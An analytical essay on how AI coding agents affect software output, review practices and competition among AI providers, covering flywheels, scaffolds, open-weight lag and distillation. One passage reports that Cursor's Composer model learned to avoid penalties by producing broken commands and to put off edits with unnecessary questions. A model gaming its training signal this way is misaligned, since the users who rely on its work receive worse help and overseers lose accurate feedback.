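Faster work ought to help a software company more than a taxi fleet, because a software company can serve a million more customers without buying cars. But writing code is only one stage of the work. Suppose a customer asks for a way to download invoices. Someone decides whether to build it and how it should work, then a developer or an agent writes the code and opens a pull request. A colleague reviews the change, and the company tests and releases it. The company benefits only if customers then use the feature.

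### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as slow as before. If a stage takes up a share p of the work and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Coding accounts for 25 to 35 per cent of the work of producing software, according to the blogger Dubach (2026). If a feature takes 100 hours, 30 of them coding, and coding becomes ten times faster, the total falls to 73 hours, which makes the whole job about 1.37 times faster. If coding took no time, the job would still take 70 hours and be about 1.43 times faster.

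A company has to reassign people to get even this much. Suppose 100 employees produce 100 changes a week, with 25 deciding what to build, 30 coding, 25 reviewing and 20 testing and releasing. If coding becomes ten times faster and everyone keeps the same job, the company still produces 100 changes a week, because the reviewers, who are the absorption limit, were already busy. If the company moves about 26 of the coders to the other stages, it can produce about 137.

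### From code to customers

Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured how much of the gain remains at each stage. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been active on the same date a year earlier, and compared the changes in their output. The table gives the increases five to seven months after adoption, as percentages of the developer's earlier output.

| Output per developer | Added by autocompletion | Added by supervised agents | Added by autonomous agents |
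|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate |

Excluding autonomous agents, commits rose by about 140 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent. The usual summary compares the same 30 per cent with a 180 per cent rise in coding activity. This slightly exaggerates how much of the gain is lost before release, because the 180 per cent includes autonomous agents. Demirer and colleagues have no estimate of these agents' effect on releases, because the agents cannot publish a release themselves.

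Autonomous agents contributed most at the pull-request stage. They raised the number of pull requests by about 41 per cent over what developers produced with autocompletion and supervised agents, while they raised commits by about 14 per cent (17 per cent on the study's rounded totals). The estimates for both pull requests and commits may be too high, and the 41 per cent counts pull requests that agents opened even if nobody accepted them.

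Supervised agents probably sped up some of the work that follows coding, as well as the coding itself. Demirer and colleagues used the autocompletion figures to fit a model in which extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the next stage. In that model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent. Supervised agents actually raised releases by 20 per cent.

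The developers chose their own tools, and people often try new tools when they are about to be busy. Adopters of Docker, a packaging tool without AI, also made 23 per cent more commits in the long run, so part of AI's apparent effect may come from when developers adopted the tools. The data cover only public projects and contain no direct measure of quality.

App stores give some idea of what happens after release. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in Apple's store, on Google Play or in Chrome's store. For Apple, Demirer and colleagues had to count ratings instead of downloads. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

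Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps fail to reach users. This may be a little too pessimistic. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that reach ten ratings falls from 21 to 14 per cent, the number that reach ten ratings still rises by a third. The data also cannot show whether the new apps are worse or just harder to find in a crowded store.

### A company that doubled its code changes

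In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a business software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90 per cent of them.

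The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than routine maintenance. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from about $2 to about $19 per pull request, which is still little compared with a developer's salary.

AI's share of the doubling is less certain. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 46 per cent at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods give 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. These methods probably underestimate the gain when the effect grows over time, as it seems to have done here. The company had unlimited AI budgets and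 many new projects, so an average firm would probably gain less.

Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. This could mean that developers get better at working with agents through practice, which would give early adopters a lead that rivals need time to match. But the models also improved during those months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Demirer and colleagues think better models are the more likely explanation. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain shrank and levelled off for months, then jumped after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. If they are right, early adopters gained little lasting advantage, because a company that starts late can use the newest model immediately.

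### METR's trial and its later updates

Randomised trials avoid the problem that keen developers adopt AI first. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran the early-2025 trial in which developers worked 19 per cent slower with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent) but thought it had made them 20 per cent faster. According to the design quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task.

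That result is now mainly of historical interest. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten who had taken part before now needed 18 per cent less time with AI, and the new recruits 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low, because between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some people refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

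METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Such a gap would arise if people use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small project. Even the lower figures may be too high, since METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025, reported smaller gains than any other group.

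### Reorganising review or removing it

A company whose reviewers can't keep up can reorganise, for example by moving developers into review or writing better automated tests, or it can let some changes through without a person checking them. Only the gains from skipping human review are part of the autonomy premium, because a company that insists on human approval can reorganise just as well as one that doesn't.

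Suppose two companies use the same agents, which propose 40 fixes a day, and each has enough reviewers to check 25. One company requires review and ships 25 fixes a day, while the other ships all 40, or 60 per cent more. If next year's agents propose 80 at both companies, the gap grows to 220 per cent. The autonomy premium therefore rises every time the agents get faster. In the gap equation, this effect is extra growth, a, rather than feedback, f, because it doesn't depend on the size of the lead. The premium disappears as soon as the cautious company drops its review requirement.

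Removing review helps only if the error rate is low enough. Suppose that reviewers catch every faulty change and that each fault reaching customers cancels the benefit of ten good fixes. If 2 per cent of the 40 changes are faulty, the net benefit is worth about 31 good fixes a day without review and 24.5 with it. If 5 per cent are faulty, the figures are 18 without review and about 24 with it. The break-even point is 3.6 per cent. A company could do better than under either policy by reviewing only the riskiest changes, if it can identify them.

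The company that He and colleagues studied did some of both. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented on fewer pull requests, 21 per cent instead of 39.

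These numbers give a rough estimate of how much the lighter review increased output. By the end, people were commenting on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. If they had no time for more, and the company had kept its old standard of commenting on 39 per cent of pull requests, total volume could have grown to only 1.7 times its earlier level, instead of 3.1 times. Relaxing the standard would then have let through about 85 per cent more changes. This is probably an upper limit, since reviewers might have found more time if the company had insisted on the old standard.

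Human review did not get faster. Among changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge and about 73 hours in 2026. The company recovered its average speed by sending fewer changes through human review.

### Errors and rework

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, although less human review would be expected to let more mistakes reach customers. Reversals per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix, after adjusting for the developers' greater overall activity.

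Perhaps the lost reviews had not been catching much. About half of all pull requests received a human approval without any comment, both before and after the surge, and nobody knows how carefully those reviewers read the code. The company may also have let mainly safe changes skip human review. Reversals are a crude measure, because developers usually repair a fault instead of undoing the whole change, and some faults stay hidden for years. He and colleagues had no data on outages or security flaws, so their results rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

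Other evidence suggests some drawbacks. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that developers of open-source projects later rewrote or deleted more of the code written by agents than of the code written by people. Some of that rewriting may be harmless, since little is lost by replacing code that took an agent five minutes. Dubach reports that DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, links AI adoption to both higher output and less stable software. By contrast, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues in which code written with AI help was no harder for other developers to extend later.

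None of this measures what happens when a company removes human review and changes nothing else. A company could find out by randomly choosing which low-risk changes skip review, then counting the faults in the reviewed and unreviewed changes over the following year.

### Whether organisations set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

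The software company largely fits this view. It had the best commercial tools and an order from its leadership, but still took ten months to double its output. This delay resembles the start of a productivity J-curve, although output never dipped. In code repositories created before 2022, AI raised developers' output by only about 12 per cent, too little to distinguish from zero, compared with 44 per cent in newer ones. Most large companies have a lot of old code.

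Kapoor and colleagues say many heads of AI companies hold the opposing view, that AI will remove the bottlenecks in the slower stages too, and call this technological determinism. Amdahl's law gives the view some support. In the company with 100 employees, making coding ten times faster raised output to 1.37 times its original level. If agents make review ten times faster as well, output rises to roughly twice the original level. Adding testing and release brings it to 3.1 times, and adding the decisions about what to build brings it to 10 times. The last stages bring the largest gains, so small gains from the first stage are weak evidence that later gains will be small.

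Agents have already begun moving into the later stages. Autocompletion helped only with writing code, but autonomous agents open pull requests themselves, and at the company in the study, AI was reviewing more changes than people were within months of the order. Because that organisational change happened quickly, organisations seem likely to delay the gains in software by months or a few years, rather than the decades that electricity took.

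Customers' time may be a firmer limit, because agents can't give people more hours to try new apps. This limit matters less to a company that writes software for its own use, as AI developers do when their agents build research tools.

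## Markets for AI models: user data, revenue and switching

The company that doubled its pull requests ended up spending far more on Claude Code. That money goes to Anthropic, which can use it to build a better agent and win more customers. People in the industry call this kind of cycle a flywheel, a term they use for three different loops.

Suppose a provider's coding agent gains 1,000 business customers. Records of their sessions show where the agent goes wrong, and the provider creates a data feedback loop by training the agent on them, since the improved agent attracts more customers. There is also a revenue loop, because the provider can spend the customers' fees on computing power to train a stronger model. A larger customer base also creates a network effect by giving other software companies a reason to connect their products to the agent, which makes it more useful to the next customer.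 A competitor with rich investors can replace the fees with their money, but it would still lack the session records. A common standard for connecting software would weaken the network effect but not the data or revenue loops.

### Learning from all users and learning about one

*Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two ways a firm can learn from customer data. Across-user learning pools data from different customers. If thousands of developers undo the same kind of edit, the provider can train its agent to stop making it, which helps all users, including new ones. Within-user learning comes from one customer's repeated use. For example, an agent may learn that a firm always tests changes to its billing code twice, which helps only that firm.

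Only across-user learning creates a network effect from data, as Hagiu and Wright explain in Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021). Within-user learning makes existing customers reluctant to leave, which helps a leader keep its share, but it doesn't improve the product for new customers. In Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t*, Hagiu and Wright think customer data usually won't let a company marginalise its competitors, though many executives expect it to.

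One reason is that data bring diminishing returns. In *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026), a firm uses data to predict something that affects the quality of its product, and each sale produces more data. Its average squared error is

σ² + 1/Ω

where σ² is randomness that nobody could predict and Ω, the firm's stock of knowledge, measures how precisely it knows everything else. Suppose σ² is 10 and each observation adds 0.01 to Ω. Ten observations give an error of 20, a hundred give 11, and a thousand give 10.1. A firm with 100 observations therefore makes little more than half the error of a rival with ten. A firm with 1,000 is only 8 per cent better than a rival with 100, although it still has ten times as much data.

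Data can still bring increasing returns at the start. A firm with little data predicts badly, sells little and so collects little data, which Farboodi and Veldkamp call a poverty trap. The firm may sell at a loss to escape it. Farboodi and Veldkamp explain free apps similarly, as a service exchanged for data. In the long run returns diminish, and data also loses value as the world changes, so a leader can't rely on old data. Data used in research and development is the exception, because it can sustain growth.

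Tests in older industries mostly fit this picture. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) found that Amazon's weekly sales forecasts for a product improved as the company gathered more weeks of sales data for it, but each additional week helped less. Having data on more products brought almost no improvement. Chiou and Tucker (2017) found little evidence that search results became less accurate when search engines began deleting search records sooner. A coding agent faces far more varied tasks than a sales forecaster, so more data may keep improving it for longer. As with driving data, most of the value is probably in the rare cases.

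### Training agents on records of their use

Cursor sells a code editor with a built-in agent and trains its own model, Composer, on customers' sessions. It collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from real use, turns users' reactions into rewards and penalties, and uses these to retrain the model. It can release a new version of the model every five hours. Cursor prefers real sessions to simulated ones because it finds developers much harder to simulate than their computers.

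The published gains are small. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Composer's edits survived 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Composer also learned to avoid penalties by producing broken commands, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. More users would not have prevented this, because the problem was how Cursor scored the sessions.

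These results show that user data help, but not that they favour the largest provider. The data would favour it only if a company with twice as many users improved noticeably faster, but Cursor's billions of tokens may already be more than it needs for common tasks.

User records could become more valuable. *Echo* (2026), which describes a system that Tencent built to learn from developers' use of its code-completion tool, argues that good human writing is finite and that agents at work supply new experience cheaply. But a company without customers can generate some of this experience itself. The *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025) says that KAT-Coder's developers ran an early version of their model inside existing coding tools, including Claude Code, and trained it on the resulting records. Those records lack the reactions of paying customers, but researchers are trying to fill that gap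 too. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users from recorded sessions.

The company that makes a model also doesn't always get the records of how people use it. When a developer uses another company's model through Cursor, Cursor sees the session. Cursor built its own model, Composer 2.5, on Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and Composer ranked third on an index of coding agents, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports. Data from Cursor's many users probably contributed to that result, but so did a lot of additional training.

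### From revenue to computing power

The revenue loop can widen a lead only if a better model brings in more revenue, the provider has money left after serving its customers, and that money buys computing power that makes the next model noticeably better.

Suppose a leader earns 20 per cent more than its rival and both spend the same share of revenue on training, so the leader has 20 per cent more computing power. Suppose also that 1 per cent more computing power makes a model 0.2 per cent better, and that customers spend 3 per cent more on a model that is 1 per cent better. The leader's revenue advantage then falls to 12 per cent in the next round. If customers spend 7 per cent more instead, it rises to 29 per cent. The lead grows only if the product of the two elasticities exceeds one, and that product is 0.6 in the first case and 1.4 in the second.

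Those numbers are invented, and the real elasticities are hard to measure, but company accounts show how much revenue goes into computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion, about 60% of revenue, on computing and infrastructure for research (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

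By November, Anthropic had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half falls due by the end of 2030, or roughly $108 billion a year. Anthropic's run rate, its recent sales pace extended over a full year, was $81 billion. The contracts are an advantage while revenue grows, but they would become a serious problem if it stopped growing.

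Investors can weaken the loop by paying for the runner-up's computers, because the leader's larger revenue then gives it less of an advantage. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, so it spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned (GameBusiness.jp, *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引*, 2026). Google can draw on its other businesses, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that the company had announced plans to raise another $80 billion for AI. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

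Extra money also buys less when computing power is scarce. The price of renting it used to fall by about 30 per cent a year, but in early 2026 it rose by 30 per cent in four months, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. After such a rise, a company whose revenue has grown by 47 per cent can buy only 13 per cent more computing power. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. This spending was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A shortage slows every company, but it most harms those that did not reserve capacity early, so it may favour those rich enough to sign long contracts.

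More computing power still seems to produce better models. Todd thinks an unusually large increase in training may explain why Anthropic's Claude Mythos was ahead of the trend in coding. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times the size. No company can make a jump like that every few months, so Mythos may have brought forward some of the gains that later models would have made.

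### Users, developers and a common standard

A chatbot has almost no network effect of its own, because a person drafting a letter gains nothing when other people use the same model. For AI agents, the most likely source of a network effect is other companies' software. For example, OpenAI has let developers write ChatGPT plug-ins for ordering groceries or searching for flights. If every developer wrote only for the largest provider, that provider would keep its customers even if its model were slightly worse.

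But a developer who has connected an accounting program to one agent can usually offer the same connection to other agents. In 2024 Anthropic published a standard for such connections, the Model Context Protocol, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. In Arthur's model, perfect copying rules out lock-in, and a shared standard comes close to perfect copying.

### Economies of scale and a change of leader

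The best-known argument that a few companies will dominate is based on costs. Vipra and Korinek (2024) point out in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that training a leading model is very expensive, while each use is cheap. If training costs $1 billion, a provider with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, and one with 10 million has to recover $100. The same model can also check code, plan holidays and edit reports, so a provider spreads the cost over many industries.

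The cost of entry has risen quickly. Vipra and Korinek say that training costs at the frontier had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. They cite estimates of $100 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $630 million for Google's first Gemini. They expected the market for the very best models to become concentrated, with intense competition among less capable models.

When Vipra and Korinek wrote, OpenAI looked hard to catch. Its models accounted for 69 per cent of spending on generative AI in 2023, including spending on Microsoft products that used them. Google had 7 per cent, and Anthropic was one of the "others". On a standard knowledge test, Anthropic's model ranked behind those of five other companies. Vipra and Korinek thought it was unclear whether anyone could compete with OpenAI and Google.

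Less than three years later, Anthropic had about 1.7 times OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI had started with far more users, revenue and outside developers, so the three loops together were not strong enough to keep it ahead. Axios attributed the change largely to Anthropic's early focus on business customers, but warned in June 2026 that the new lead "could be fleeting".

Falling prices also suggest strong competition. In early 2024 OpenAI charged $30 for a million tokens from GPT-4, while Cursor now charges $2.50 for the same amount from Composer 2.5, a far more capable model. Some of this drop reflects lower costs, and customers may not notice the saving, because agents use many more tokens than chatbots did. But even Anthropic, the leader, lost about $600 million in revenue to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs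 jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them, and with the same usage, its revenue would have grown by 52 per cent instead of 47.

Customers may not need the best model for much of their everyday work. In *SWE-WhatIf*, 16 users of coding agents each replayed part of one of their own sessions with three different agents, without knowing which was which. Twelve concluded that a smaller, cheaper model would have been enough. The sample is small, and each replay lasted at most three turns, too short to show how an agent handles a day's work alone. But if the result holds more widely, a small improvement to the best model brings in little extra revenue from ordinary tasks, which weakens the revenue loop.

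A market can stay concentrated even when its leader changes. The fastest trading firms in London swapped places while staying far ahead of everyone else, and a few AI companies could do the same if training costs keep rising. *Concentrating Intelligence*, a later paper on the same market, describes fierce competition among the leading companies but warns that economies of scale could tip the market towards one of them. It also raises concerns about vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of supply, such as cloud computing and the models that run on it.

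### The cost of switching agents

A customer that uses AI only to answer questions can change provider in minutes. Cursor's customers can choose another company's model from a menu, and the KAT-Coder developers ran their own model inside Claude Code. Replacing an agent that has worked for a firm for a year could be harder, because it may have access to the firm's email and payroll, hold notes on how the firm likes things done, and be part of dozens of routine procedures.

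Suppose a firm's agent saves it 12 hours a month now that it has learned the firm's habits. A rival's agent would save 11 hours a month at first, rising steadily to 13 after a year. If the firm switches, it loses about three hours over the first six months and regains them over the next six, so it should switch only if it expects to keep the new agent for more than a year. When the best model changes every few months, waiting for the current supplier to catch up may be better.

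Switching providers could also reduce the benefit a firm gets from autonomous agents. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals about twice as often as newcomers do. If that trust is specific to one product, a firm that switches may go back to approving each step for a while and lose the advantage of an agent that works overnight. A bank or hospital would probably also want a new security review before giving another company's agent the same access.

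Better agents may make it easier, as well as harder, for a firm to switch providers. An agent's notes and instructions are mostly ordinary text, which a rival's agent can read. Agents can also do much of the tedious work of moving a firm's procedures to a new system.

So far there is little sign that customers are locked in. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn, and the company offers discounts to those that commit to a minimum spend over several years. It would need these discounts less if customers already found it hard to leave. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than it had earned in the previous three months. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes treats switching costs as something Anthropic still has to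 create.

The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's net revenue retention, which Rijo reports was about 900 per cent in September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Keeping a customer can therefore be worth far more than the customer currently pays, so even a modest switching cost could protect a lot of future revenue. The figure doesn't show that customers couldn't leave, or that they weren't also buying more from OpenAI.

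### Whether revenue is widening the lead

Of the three loops, the revenue loop has the strongest evidence. Anthropic's accounts show that it spends billions of dollars of its sales revenue on research computing. By comparison, the measured gains from user data are a few per cent, and a common standard has weakened the network effect. However, OpenAI can also spend its revenue on research computing, so the evidence that revenue buys better models doesn't show that the company with more revenue extends its lead.

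If it did, Anthropic should now be growing faster than OpenAI. Todd asked in early 2026 whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year once it had caught up, or slow to OpenAI's three- or fourfold. The table compares the two companies since then. The run rates come from EconoTimes, TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI's second-quarter figure is calculated from the growth of nearly 50 per cent reported in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

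| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April to June | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion | 1.7 |
| Revenue, July to September | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion | 1.7 |
| Run rate, end of September | $71 billion | about $50 billion | 1.4 |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion (October) | about $50 billion (November) | 1.6 |

In the third quarter the loop was running at both companies, but they grew at almost the same rate, so the proportional gap between them stayed the same. Their combined revenue grew at an annual pace of just under fivefold, close to the 4.7-fold growth that Todd reports for leading AI companies in 2025 and well below the eightfold pace of early 2026.

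Anthropic then moved ahead again in October, while OpenAI's sales stalled. A couple of months is too short to tell compounding from ordinary swings in popularity, and the companies may calculate their run rates differently. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to unpopular models and an impressive one from OpenAI. If he is right, customers respond strongly to quality, which is necessary for a lead to grow, but they also move their spending quickly when a rival releases something better.

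## Copying AI agents and dividing the profits

If customers leave as soon as a rival offers something better, a leader's profits depend on how long its rivals take to catch up. Some parts of an AI agent are much easier to copy than others. Suppose an insurer has an agent that settles simple car claims overnight, without anyone approving the payments. It runs on a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. The tools let it look up policies and send money. It also uses private data, such as records of which past claims were fraudulent. The insurer has reorganised its workflow so that staff see only disputed claims.

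| Part | How a competing insurer can get it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Subscribe to the same one | Minutes |
| | Run a free model that is as good | 4 to 10 months after the original |
| Scaffold | Download an open-source one | Days |
| Tools | Connect its own systems to the agent | Weeks |
| Private data | Collect its own claims records | Years, unless it already has them |
| Workflow | Retrain staff and change who approves what | Months to years |

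The times for tools, data and workflow are rough guesses, because firms differ so much. The software company that ordered its developers to double their output needed ten months, even with the best commercial tools. Private data protect the insurer mainly against start-ups, since other established insurers have their own claims records.

### What a scaffold adds

Researchers measure a scaffold's contribution by changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed. The choice of scaffold mattered a lot with older models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 23.2 per cent of the problems in a standard coding test with one open-source scaffold and 38.8 per cent with another. Scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent, and some of that variation probably reflects the difference between the two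 models.

AI companies' own scores with proprietary scaffolds were 2 to 4 per cent above the best open-source results. The survey attributes the gap to the scaffolds, but it counts choosing between several attempts and using more computing power as scaffolding. A rival can copy both by paying for more computing power.

A more careful comparison, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found almost no difference. Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Anthropic's proprietary Claude Code and in two open-source scaffolds, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent is very simple, and its only tool is a command line. Across four models and 445 coding tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

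Liu and Han also repeated runs without changing anything, because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the result for 13 per cent of tasks. Changing the scaffold also changed the result for 13 per cent, while changing the model changed it for 26 per cent. Even Claude Opus 5.5 did no better on the hardest tasks in Claude Code, which Anthropic also makes, and its gain of about 2 points on the easier ones could be chance.

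Scaffolds still matter in some circumstances. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a very short working memory and had the scaffold shorten old tool results as the memory filled up. With this change, the model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. Liu and Han found that OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it stopped when an answer exceeded the length limit. A competitor could copy Lewis's change, or a fix for OpenCode's length-limit problem, in an afternoon.

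A scaffold can also save money. Liu and Han calculated costs from list prices and found that the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10 per cent more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as much with another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a larger difference in token use, with one open-source scaffold using 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. This is hard to believe, because the more economical scaffold reportedly used only about 750 tokens a turn, and an agent normally rereads its history each turn. The scaffolds may have counted tokens differently.

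These tests probably undervalue scaffolds for autonomous work. The agents ran in sealed environments where they could do no damage, so the results didn't reflect the value of a scaffold that blocks dangerous commands. A company that lets an agent handle its payroll unsupervised would pay for that protection.

### The Claude Code leak

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of its scaffold, Claude Code. A routine update included a file that let anyone reconstruct the original program, and within hours people had saved complete copies on GitHub (InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, 2026). The leak exposed more than 512,000 lines of code. *Inside Claude Code* reports that users had made over 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic removed it. One developer reportedly began rebuilding parts of it in other programming languages the same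 day, under the name Claw Code (Value the Markets' *Anthropic Unintentionally Reveals Claude Code Source Code in Security Breach*).

The leak did no visible harm to Anthropic's sales. Its revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, though that figure covers all its products, and nobody knows how much it would have earned without the leak. The leak didn't include the model, so anyone who ran the copied code with Claude still had to pay Anthropic.

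The copies also didn't go out of date quickly. When Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old version of Claude Code, the number of tasks it solved, out of 45, was within one of the number it solved in the newer version. A year of work on the scaffold had made no measurable difference to the agent's success on difficult coding problems, so a rival with an old copy had little to catch up on.

### How far behind open-weight models are

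Models are harder to copy than scaffolds, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index to estimate how far these models trail the best closed ones. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date when the world's best model was not clearly better. It counts the time since that date as the lag, then averages the lags over the whole period.

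From January to May 2026, the average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model must outscore the closed one, not just come within the margin of error. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. That beat OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). By the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

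The true lag may be longer, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. For hacking ability, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026.

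Open-weight developers have often matched a closed model's test scores in less time than older industries took to learn how a rival's new product or process worked. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American manufacturers and found that rivals generally had this knowledge in detail within about a year. They learned about products sooner than processes, since anyone can buy a product and take it apart. Knowing how something works is only the first step towards making it. Open-weight developers may be faster because they can match a model's results without knowing how its developer trained it.

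A steady lag of a few months means the leaders keep their lead without extending it. But as in the model of Nelson and Phelps, the same delay leaves followers further behind in capability when the technology improves faster. The four-month lag in early 2026 equaled about 8 points on Epoch AI's index, the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### Distillation

One way to catch up is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Developers send problems to a strong "teacher" model, keep the good answers, and train a "student" model to give similar ones. If the teacher is an agent, the student can also learn from the steps it took. This saves the developers much of the cost of finding good solutions themselves. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes one such project. Researchers at Shanghai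 Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model is disputed, and OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

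OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month (Taipei Times, 2026), and Google has described attempts to extract Gemini's abilities (Just Security). In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of the practice (MeriTalk) and called it the core of those companies' AI strategy (CyberScoop). China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said developers everywhere use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

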